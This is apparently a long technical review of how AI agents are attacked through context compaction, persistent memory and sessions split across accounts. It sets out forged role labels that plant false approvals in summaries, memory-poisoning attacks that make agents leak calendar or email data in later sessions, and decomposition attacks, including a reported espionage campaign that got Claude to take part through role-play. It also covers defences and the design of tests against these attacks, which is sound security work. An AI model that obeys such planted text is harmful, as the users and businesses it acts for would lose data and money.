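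On the programming tasks, the instructions contained three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

These results show that compaction doesn't always make an agent worse at its task. They don't contradict Chen's finding, because the scores measure whether the program works, not whether the agent followed the rules while writing it. The agent could recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The study doesn't confirm that losing the rules caused cheating, since some agents had started to cheat before the first compaction.

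In 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. Summaries omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. The last group would include the staff member's instruction not to refund the headphones yet.

Salle and colleagues also cite *Lost in Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which only about 17% of user constraints survived compaction. That benchmark used mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows and simulated compaction by cutting conversations at 100,000 tokens. The gap between 17% and 81% is a reason to measure survival in the product being tested instead of using a published rate.

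### How hostile text acquires the user's authority

The forged role markers described earlier imitate a message to the model that answers the customer. In *Compaction Laundering* (2026), Dabirsiaghi uses them against the model that summarizes the conversation.

Before summarising a conversation, some agents join all the messages into one string, with a plain-text label such as "User" before each. If a web page or file in the conversation contains an imitation of that label, the software leaves it in. The summarising model then cannot distinguish the attacker's line from a genuine user message, and may record it as something the user wanted. Other agents keep each message in a separate field with its role attached, so text in a tool result cannot change that result's role.

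Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in nine coding agents' conversations, with 15 runs per agent across three models. The test used each agent's own summary prompt and method of preparing the messages, but not the complete product. In the five agents that flatten messages, 87% to 100% of the summaries presented the approval as the user's. None did in the four agents that keep roles separate. Codex's summaries, from one of those four, often still included the approval but attributed it to a document.

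The nine agents also use different summary prompts, so this comparison alone cannot prove that flattening is the cause. In a more direct test on one agent, pi, summaries attributed the attacker's text to the user in 87% of cases with the forged label and 6% without it.

A false approval in the summary leads to an action only some of the time. Dabirsiaghi ran the complete pi agent in a container, where it read a setup guide from the attacker's website and declined to run a script the guide recommended. After compaction, the user asked only what came next. The agent ran the script in three of six sessions with the forged approval and in none of five without it. A difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the test shows that the attack can work but gives only a rough idea of how often.

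The agent was less likely to act on an approval in longer conversations. In staged tests, the forged approval reached the summary every time, but the agent acted on it in five of five runs at 26,000 tokens and two of five at 263,000. A real approval from the user produced the same counts, so the agent was not detecting the forgery. When the conversation contained a detailed refusal based on an inspection of the script, the agent ran the script in only 1 of 50 runs. That refusal usually survived compaction, but in the live test it survived only about half the time.

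### Plain data is harder to recognise than an instruction

An attacker may not need a forged label or an instruction, because a security check can mistake a compaction summary for the user's own words. Fei and colleagues studied Progent, a program that reads a user's request and lists the tool calls the agent may make. Progent treats the latest user message as the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the product inserted its summary as a user message.

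In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked it to read a notice. The attacker had written the notice, which contained a different account number but no instruction to use it. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's list of allowed actions permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when it was based on the summary, and in none when it was based on the user's own messages. Using a stronger model to write the list reduced the 91% rate to 59%.

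These figures depend on a change to Progent, which normally writes its list once per session. Fei and colleagues made it write a new list for each request because, with a fixed list, the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. A fixed list would prevent the summary from influencing the decision, but it would make the agent much less useful.

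Newer models recognised injected *instructions* well. Two of them marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely marked an account number presented as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any program can do if it has only the text and no separate record of who wrote it:

$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

$p_L$ is the probability that the program accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ is the probability that it accepts one from the attacker's record. $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the distributions of the complete text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much $P_L$ and $P_A$ differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the distance is 0.1, a program that accepts 95% of legitimate values must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the format perfectly, the distance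 is zero and the program must accept both equally often.

False approvals can also appear without an attacker. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined summaries written by two small open-weight models in simulated office and coding tasks. On new tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained an approval that the record did not support. Replacing those sentences with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu decided to pool these runs only after seeing results. In a later set of 48 runs, it reduced them from 17 to 11. The models invented restrictions more often than approvals, but the planned test found no clear effect of the invented restrictions on what the agent did next.

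### What the defences protect

Pinning keeps a rule outside the part of the conversation that the product summarises. In Chen's version, the software copies the rules into a separate buffer, inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still there. This reduced violations to zero on all seven models, with and without the basic attacks, and added about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted history.

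Before a rule can be pinned, someone has to identify the sentence that states it, which is difficult if the staff member only implied the rule. The model also may not follow a pinned rule. Violations rose to 17% when a recent message was falsely presented as coming from the operator and claimed to cancel the pinned rule. Adding a note that conversation text could not override the rule reduced violations only to 10%.

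Fei and colleagues keep user messages verbatim and sign each one when it arrives. After compaction, the agent continues from a summary, while the permission program receives all the user messages in their original order. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the program permits no actions. When the agent worked from the summary, no attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked episodes. The agent completed 19 of the users' tasks with the summary presented as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction. It completed 26 when it worked from the user's messages alone, but one attack succeeded, and that attack had also worked without compaction.

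This protects only what the user stated. If a customer asks the shop to refund "the card in my order record", the money goes to whichever card the record lists, so the shop must protect that record separately. The shop must also distinguish customer messages from staff messages, because accurately preserving a customer's claim of approval does not verify it.

To label sources, the software must track where each statement came from. The simplest measure in Dabirsiaghi's flattening agents is to neutralise imitation labels before joining the messages, or keep the roles in separate fields. Checking each statement attributed to the user against the user's real messages caught 77% of false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Dabirsiaghi did not test this check against an attacker who knew how it worked. A warning in the summary prompt stopped only about 13% to 25% of false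 attributions.

The summary also needs to be labeled with the correct source. Fei and colleagues tested Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews risky actions, before and after OpenAI began attributing summaries to the assistant in October 2026. When the summary was altered to include a false payment request, Guardian approved 5 of 33 attempted payments before the change and none of 33 after it.

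Removing suspicious details is less reliable. When Fei and colleagues asked the summarising model to leave out account numbers, Progent's new lists still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes, because many of the lists did not restrict the recipient.

### Testing before, after and with the rule restored

For the shop, the tester starts with a conversation in which a staff member forbids a refund until the headphones come back. The tester then adds ordinary questions until the history is just below the threshold, and saves a copy of the conversation and the order record so that every version can start from the same place. Chu used this kind of replay, with four runs per version and the same random seeds.

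The final message is always the same request for the $180 refund. The assistant might refuse only because the amount exceeds the $100 limit, which would confuse the result, so the tester first records a valid $180 approval that depends on the return.

| Version | What the model receives | Refunds in 50 runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | The full history | 1 |
| After compaction | The product's summary | 14 |
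| Rule restored | The same summary plus the staff member's exact instruction | 2 |
| Filler added | The same summary plus an irrelevant sentence of equal length | 13 |

In this example, restoring the rule removes almost all of the increase and adding a sentence of filler does not, so the missing rule is the likely cause. If the restored version still produced 13 refunds, the tester would look for another cause in the summary, such as a false approval. The tester can also run a version in which nobody ever states the rule, to see whether the assistant would refuse the request anyway.

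The 50 runs should be spread across several summaries, because the model may write a different one each time. If 30% of summaries omit the instruction, a test with a single summary has a 70% chance of missing the problem. With ten summaries and five runs from each, the chance that all ten contain the instruction is about 3% ($0.7^{10}$). The restored and filler versions must use the same ten summaries as the ordinary version.

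To test whether planted content survives summarization, the tester runs the same conversation with and without one planted line in an order record. The tester records separately whether the line reached the summary, which source the summary gives for it, and whether the assistant paid the refund. The next customer message must be neutral and fixed in advance. In Dabirsiaghi's live sessions, the agent did not run the script in any of three attempts when that message was a bare acknowledgement, but an urgent request to finish the work led it to run the script even in sessions without the forged line.

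Filling a million-token window for every run would be expensive, so testers often lower the compaction threshold. Fei and colleagues set Codex to compact at 15,000 tokens. A lower threshold is good for finding failures, but the failure rates may not match those in normal use; pi's results, for example, differed between 26,000 and 263,000 tokens. Some runs should therefore use the product's normal settings.

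An assessor with access only to the shop's chat window can compare the assistant before and after a long conversation, but cannot restore the rule inside the summary. Repeating the rule in a customer message would change both its position and its authority. To restore it, the assessor needs a test copy of the product in which they can edit the model's input. If the provider returns an encrypted summary, as OpenAI does, the assessor can add the rule next to it as a developer message. This tests whether pinning the rule would work, but cannot show what the summary contained.

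## Persistent memory and attacks that act in a later session

A compaction summary normally belongs to one conversation, but persistent memory carries information into later sessions. A false statement stored there can outlast the conversation that produced it. Memory poisoning means causing a product to store false or hostile content in persistent memory.

Suppose a customer chats with a shop's assistant about parcel sizes, then asks it to remember, as a preference, that a supervisor has pre-approved refunds on the account. The assistant saves the note. Three weeks later, the customer opens a new chat and asks for a $180 refund. The product gives the model the note along with the customer's saved clothing size, and the assistant issues the refund. The customer made the false claim and the refund request in separate conversations.

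### Four stages between the planted text and the harm

To succeed, the attack has to pass four stages:

1. **Admission.** The product decides that something is worth remembering. In some products the model makes this decision and calls a memory tool, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and picks out facts. The attack ends here if the product refuses to save claims from untrusted sources.
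2. **Storage.** The product writes the note, often reworded or shortened, and may later merge it with other notes or overwrite it. Any of these steps can remove the part the attacker needs.
3. **Retrieval.** In a later session, the product chooses which memories to show the model. Some products include all of them, and others select those closest in meaning to the request. A note that the product passes over does nothing in that session, but it stays in the store.
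4. **Action.** The model follows the note or ignores it. Even if it follows the note, a refund tool that checks approvals itself can still stop the payment.

The chance that the whole attack works is the product of four conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(A)\cdot P(S \mid A)\cdot P(R \mid S)\cdot P(U \mid R)$$

The attack succeeds only if the product admits the content ($A$), the store contains the harmful part ($S$), the product retrieves it ($R$), and the model uses it ($U$). If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 66% of the time. Most papers merge the first two stages into one "injection rate".

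A test that ends after the first session can show only that the system accepted and stored the attacker's note, and only if the tester inspects the memory store, because the reply is a polite confirmation or an ordinary answer to an unrelated question. A single-request harness also resets the system before the next case, which deletes the note before anything can retrieve it.

An assistant can write to persistent memory without the customer asking it to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four events that can cause a write: an explicit instruction, a standing rule to save useful information, compaction, and an agent's own decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. A false approval that enters a compaction summary can therefore also end up in persistent memory.

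### The attacker's own messages

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong and colleagues introduced MINJA, an attack on agents that keep records of past tasks and retrieve them as examples for new ones. The attacker has no access to the memory store and only sends queries and reads the replies. The records created from these queries lead the agent through wrong reasoning steps when it later handles a different query that the attacker chose in advance. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, put MINJA's injection rate at over 95% and its attack success rate at 70%, both under what they call idealized conditions.

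Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider this kind of attacker impractical because sending queries to another person's assistant requires that person's login. This is a good objection for a personal assistant with a private memory, but it fails where several users share a memory. It also fails in the shop, where the customer attacks the shop and can use their own login to poison their own preference memory.

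### Documents and web pages that the assistant reads

An attacker targeting someone else's assistant can plant the text in something that person will ask it to read. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this attack sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document, web page or code repository and wants the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

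One language model proposes a reusable template for the planted text, the researchers try it on a batch of documents, and another model explains the failures so that the first can revise the template. A further step rewords the false memory to bring its meaning closer to requests the user is likely to make later, which makes it more likely to be retrieved.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 document-goal pairs. In 200 of the pairs, the goal was to change what an agent does with its tools. To test retrieval and action, they added poisoned memories to a store of harmless ones and opened a new session without the document. The table shows the results for the tool-use goals when the model controls its own memory tool and the later request is related to the false memory.

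| Model | False memory stored | Retrieved, once stored | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differ most in the first column. Claude often explicitly refused to save the planted memory, but when such a memory was already stored and the product retrieved it, Claude acted on it in 60% of cases. For goals that concerned preferences or beliefs, Claude stored the false memory 64.2% of the time.

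End to end, 3.0% to 66.0% of attacks with tool-use goals succeeded, depending on the model. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.7% for Claude, close to the bottom of that range, and 79% for GPT-5.4, well above the top. These are only rough estimates because the rates for the later stages came from separate experiments with their own samples. A tester who needs the end-to-end rate has to run the whole chain.

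When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, retrieval fell to 13–18%, and at most 5% of attacks succeeded end to end. A tester who plants a false note about refunds and then asks about opening hours will probably see nothing wrong.

How often a model stores a false memory also depends on the attack and the product setup, so each figure describes a model in a particular setup. GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 97.0% of the tool-use cases with the optimized template, but in only 3.0% with a simpler method that hides the memory in an invented user review. GPT-5.5's storage rate also dropped when the researchers gave it the document format and memory instructions of a Claude-style or Gemini-style product.

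### Documents given to coding agents

Coding agents run on the user's computer, where they can change files and send messages. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tests a Persistent Memory Poisoning Attack (PMPA) on two of them, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. The user gives the agent a quiz question as text, a PDF or an image. The middle of the question contains a request to remember a rule, phrased as if the user had written it. One rule tells the agent to invite an extra person whenever it creates a calendar event. When the user asks for an ordinary calendar event in a new session, the agent also sends the attacker an invitation with the details.

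The test used 360 such documents and covered email, calendar, shared-document and form tasks. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the Claude Code figures don't measure how Anthropic's own models behave.

| Agent and model | Data leaked in first session | Rule stored | Data leaked in later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.5% | 69.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2% | 69.4% | 82.5% |
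| Claude Code, Qwen3-Max | 6.4% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.9% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen3-Max | 43.3% | 68.1% | 30.8% |

For Claude Code, the rate in the last column is higher than the storage rate in every row. An attack can't succeed through memory more often than the agent stores the rule, so the last column must describe sessions that started with the rule already in memory. Multiplying Claude Code's average storage rate (66.9%) by its average later rate (81.7%) gives an end-to-end rate of roughly 55%. For OpenClaw, the same calculation gives about 41%.

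The first column shows how much a one-session test could have found. With Qwen3-Max on Claude Code, a tester who checked every tool call in the first session would have seen a leak in 6.4% of runs, although the agent stored the rule in 61.7%. On OpenClaw, the same test would often have caught the problem, because the agent frequently acted on the rule immediately. A tester who read only the answers would have missed nearly everything on both, since the agents answered 81% to 93% of the quiz questions correctly.

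Huang and colleagues also put up to five harmless tasks between the planting and the trigger. This seems to have lowered the attack's success rate, though unevenly, but they report no consistent decline. After five tasks, the rate was below its starting value in all eight combinations of agent and task. For calendar events, it dropped only 3.3 points on each agent, which is one run in 30, but for forms on Claude Code it fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

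### A storage rate is not an attack success rate

Torres and colleagues developed GhostWriter, an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

The researchers tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems with four models each, five times per scenario. Before each attack, they reset the memory to a snapshot of a simulated working week. The assistants stored about 98% of the payloads, and about 60% activated.

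The paper is inconsistent about what the 60% is a share of. It first defines activation as measured after retrieval, which would make the 60% a share of retrieved memories only. It later attributes another attack's low activation rate to low retrieval, which makes sense only if the rate also counts memories the assistant never retrieved. The two readings can differ widely because retrieval averaged about 94% with the GPT and DeepSeek models but fell as low as 57% in one of the other combinations. At 57% retrieval, a 60% activation rate among retrieved memories would mean that about a third of stored payloads cause harm. Under either reading, quoting 98% as the attack's success rate overstates it by more than half.

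In the same experiment, Torres and colleagues also sent the assistants a standard prompt injection from the AgentDojo benchmark. The assistants stored it about as often as GhostWriter's payloads, but it activated at most 16.7% of the time in later sessions because it wasn't worded to match a future request.

Published figures mix these quantities. Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 50% on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, but this is a storage rate, because they count an attack as successful if the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the memory store afterwards. The opposite mistake is to quote only the last stage's rate. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the sleeper study's conditional activation rate is not an end-to-end attack rate. The sleeper study's introduction labels the 60% to 89% in the last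 column of the first table as retrieval rates.

### Attacks on deployed products

Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had already worked in their experiments and tried them by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These counts can't serve as success rates for the products because the attacks were selected for having already worked, which also explains how Claude can reach 96% here and 6.5% in the table. They do show that the laboratory setups were close enough to the real products for the attacks to transfer, at least up to the point of storing the false memory.

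Dash and colleagues list three earlier findings of similar weaknesses by security researchers: Johann Rehberger's 2025 work on Google's Gemini, a 2025 report on Amazon Bedrock by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, and a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender team. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes the Gemini attack as delayed tool invocation, in which the planted text doesn't call the memory tool immediately. Dash and colleagues describe a similar method that delays the memory write until the user gives a common affirmative answer. The write looks more legitimate because it follows something the user typed.

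Microsoft's report describes recommendation poisoning, in which a page plants a lasting preference for some product or company in the assistant's memory. The attack has an obvious commercial motive and needs no stolen data or payment. In the sleeper experiments, commercial manipulation was also among the easiest goals to plant in memory. The user may never notice, because a slightly biased recommendation looks like any other.

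There is good evidence that such attacks work on real products, but how often real attackers use them is much less certain because researchers' demonstrations don't measure that.

### Do laboratory conditions flatter the attacks?

Sunil and colleagues argue that the robustness of these attacks in realistic deployments remains understudied, and there are several reasons to expect lower success rates there. *Hijacking Agent Memory* points out that earlier attacks often assume the product stores the attacker's text directly. Many current products first extract facts from a conversation and rewrite them, which makes the older attacks ineffective. In GhostWriter's results, only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two memory systems that transform content before saving it, stored fewer than 100% of the payloads. This protection may not last, however, because *Hijacking Agent Memory* also presents an attack that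 gets past the rewriting.

A nearly empty memory store also helps the attacker. The simulated week in the GhostWriter tests contained only 32 emails and calendar events, so there was little else to retrieve instead of the planted note. A real assistant may hold thousands of memories, several of which could match the request better or contradict the note.

The last stage is hard for the attacker when the agent can look up the truth. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at planting memories and getting the victim to retrieve them. But the victim also had a tool that returned the correct value, and it often gave the right answer even after seeing the false memory. The study is small, but it suggests that the shop's assistant should look up approvals in the order system and never in the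 preference memory.

*MemIncept* describes a related difficulty for attackers. Memories that change an agent's behaviour tend to look malicious, and harmless-looking ones tend to have little effect. The paper proposes using a set of harmless-looking queries that work together, a kind of attack that filters also have trouble with.

### What a check at the moment of writing misses

The obvious place for a defence is the moment of writing, since a note that never enters the store can't do harm later. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how far this goes with 1,227 cases and ten models. They divided the attacks by how visible the harm is when the product writes the note:

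- A direct attack is one harmful record, such as a false address for a server.
- In a split attack, each record looks harmless, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves several together.
- A dormant attack is a record that matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to copy the month-end report to an outsider.

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent's later behaviour matched the attacker's goal.

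| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Weighting by source at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check cut the success of direct attacks by about nine tenths, but that of split attacks by only a little over half. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a structural blind spot. The argument is convincing for split attacks, because a filter that reads one record at a time has no harmful record to find. It is weaker for dormant attacks, because an instruction to send a report to a stranger already looks suspicious when the agent stores it. The check cut the success of dormant attacks by almost two thirds, and a better filter might catch more of them.

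To find out which memories caused a bad result, Gao and colleagues deleted records and ran the same request again. For two records $i$ and $j$, they calculate

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the reply when record $i$ is missing, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change when both are. Suppose the shop's memory holds one note that Dana handles this customer's refunds and another that Dana has approved everything on the account. If the assistant pays only when it has both notes, deleting either one stops the payment, and $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the notes contribute separately, half of the effect each, $\Omega$ is zero. If either note is enough by itself, deleting one changes nothing and $\Omega$ is $-1$, so a tester who deletes only one of two duplicates could wrongly clear them both. In the benchmark, removing the planted records turned about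 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers back into correct ones, which is good evidence that the memories caused them.

Evaluators who check an agent one step at a time face the same difficulty. Two University of Calgary researchers simulated 2,614 trajectories, each the full series of steps an agent takes, with four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. One of them describes the work in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, published in Homeland Security Newswire. Slow-drift and trigger attacks could pass evaluations of individual steps, and their effects appeared in later interactions. The article supports Gao and colleagues' explanation but gives no rates, so it does not show how large the effect is.

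### Defences at the later stages

General prompt-injection detectors miss most false facts that contain no command. Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for injections in their emails. It flagged 85% of the emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that politely described a new colleague who should receive copies. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, flagged no emails of either kind.

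Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, assesses each candidate memory by its source, its sensitivity and whether it could change the agent's behaviour, then screens memories again at retrieval. Its strictest policy for saving memories reduced the share of polite payloads that entered the store to an average of 15% on three of the models, but 77% still got through on Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because the small model struggled with the long checklist. Adding the retrieval screen brought the attack's end-to-end success rate below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

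Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic optimizer to write instructions telling the assistant not to form memories from documents. With these instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs in 6.2% of cases. When the attack could adapt to the instructions, the rate rose to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini stored none in either test.

Warnings also work better before a rule is stored than after. Huang and colleagues placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent to ask for confirmation before it saved rules from outside sources or acted on stored rules in ways that might disclose information. In the calendar tests, this cut storage of rules from PDFs and images to below 7%, but Claude Code still stored rules from text 84.4% of the time and OpenClaw 66.7%. Once the rule was in memory, the same reminder had almost no effect, and about 97% of later sessions on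 both agents leaked data. A shop that adds such a warning after an attack therefore also has to find and delete any malicious rules already in memory.

Some defences monitor how the agent uses its memories. Leong's *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (2026) observed that in some designs, a successful attack has to make the agent call the memory tool before sending an email, which leaves a recognisable sequence in the log. This sequence is visible only if the product recalls memories through a tool call, and many products insert them into the prompt automatically instead. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to an action.

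*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest guarantee. Its software hides untrusted memories from the main model, which sees only opaque references to them. Before a stored value from an outside source can reach a sensitive tool, a person or a separate verifying model has to confirm the exact value. Jiang and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that no such value can bypass this check, and they observed no successful attacks when they tested the software on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant memory attacks. The proofs don't cover wrong decisions by the person or verifying model. A confirmation also remains valid for the same value and tool in later tasks, even if the purpose is different.

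PerMIT treats whatever the user types as trusted. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user is the potential victim, but in the shop the customer who types the false approval is the attacker. The shop would have to treat staff as the trusted users and let only them confirm refunds.

Testing any of these defences means checking separately what the product wrote to memory, what it retrieved, and what the assistant did. *MemoryDojo* (2026) also tracks whether poisoned content spreads into new memories during later sessions, which matters when a tester has to clear the memory between cases.

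## Attacks divided among sessions, accounts and users

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless, sends them in separate sessions and combines the answers outside the product. This can work even if the product stores nothing between sessions, which makes it safe from memory poisoning, because the attacker keeps the answers.

Suppose someone wants to find a former partner who has moved away. In one chat, they ask the shop's assistant whether a certain order is in that person's name. In a second, they ask which depot will deliver it, and in a third, when it will be delivered. The shop might reasonably give any one of these answers to a person with an order number, but together the answers show where and when to wait for the former partner.

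Each session starts from the same fresh state:

$$(r_i, S_i) = P(q_i, S_0), \qquad y = C(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

Here $i$ numbers the sessions, $y$ is the harmful result, and $C$ is the attacker's step of combining the replies. A single-request test correctly passes each reply. A test of one conversation also contains only one piece. A tester who puts all the pieces into one conversation is testing a different attack, which the model is more likely to recognise.

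### What the pieces add up to

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually doesn't. One task was to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. The pair succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama succeeded in at most 3.3%, even when it did both steps itself. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. These models are old, but testers still face the same problem. Opus wrote only harmless code, so a test of its replies would not have revealed the attack.

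Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a benchmark called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). It measures uplift, the help an attacker gets from a strong model beyond what a weak, unguarded one provides:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\mathrm{attack}}(T) - r_{\mathrm{weak}}(T)$$

$T$ is a set of harmful tasks, and each $r$ is the share of them that the attacker completes. The main set has 50 multiple-choice biology questions, which weak models usually get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. In the decomposition attack, a weak model writes harmless-looking sub-questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses those answers to choose an option. The table gives the share of questions each method answered correctly.

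| Strong model | Asked directly | Best single-turn jailbreak | Crescendo | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had the largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the other attacks best. However, a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing but not by refusing, so the fair baseline for GPT-5's 50.6% is the weak model's near-chance score, not the 1.3%. The uplift was smaller on cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them to begin with.

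Neither study shows how much the separation itself contributes. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this by giving nine models the same sub-tasks in three ways. On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when one prompt contained everything, 26% when the sub-tasks came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Refusals also became less common. The effect varied widely between models, and splitting made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. The study covered only two harmful goals and counted a run as successful if it completed half of a checklist, so a stricter threshold would give different rates.

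### A real campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers' software split the work into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" and gave them to separate Claude agents. It also kept track of the attack and combined results from several sessions.

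The operators deceived Claude by splitting up the work and by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Claude also kept context across sessions over several days, so the attackers' software did not hold all the state. According to the report, Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained, and then banned the accounts it identified. The report doesn't describe how the attackers divided the work among those accounts.

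### What a defender has to link

A defender has to connect the pieces of a divided task to recognise it, and the most obvious way is by account. Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps, using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single prompts from decomposition attacks, and 0.76 after training on such prompts. The researchers then had a model read up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts together. This raised Llama 3 70B's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama Guard's only from 0.76 to 0.79. Linking seems to help most when the model reasons well about the collected prompts.

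The defender also has to decide how far back to look. Checking a window of recent requests worked when half of them were harmful, but an attacker could push the earlier pieces of an attack out of the window by sending harmless requests. Keeping the most suspicious prompts regardless of age worked better, although enough harmless requests still caused many more false alarms.

Topic is another possible link. Isak and Dressman had experts list the components of several attacks, such as a form that captures passwords. Their detector, Magnet, marks which components the assistant has supplied to each user, in any session, and raises an alarm when the user has enough of them for one attack. They compared it with two other detectors on 336 scenarios:

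| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Reads the user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Tracks components (Magnet) | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement comes from linking sessions at all. If half the scenarios were attacks, the last two detectors differ by only about five attacks. Magnet also can't recognise an attack unless an expert has listed its components.

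Both studies assume that the attacker stays on one account. Brown and colleagues point out that switching accounts takes effort and may look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment card, device or IP address. An attacker whose accounts share none of these is harder to detect.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical cases. In both, three accounts each request one part of a harmful task. In one case a single attacker owns all three accounts, and in the other they belong to unrelated people. The provider receives the same requests at the same times in both cases, so its software cannot distinguish them and must treat them the same way, however closely it analyzes the text.

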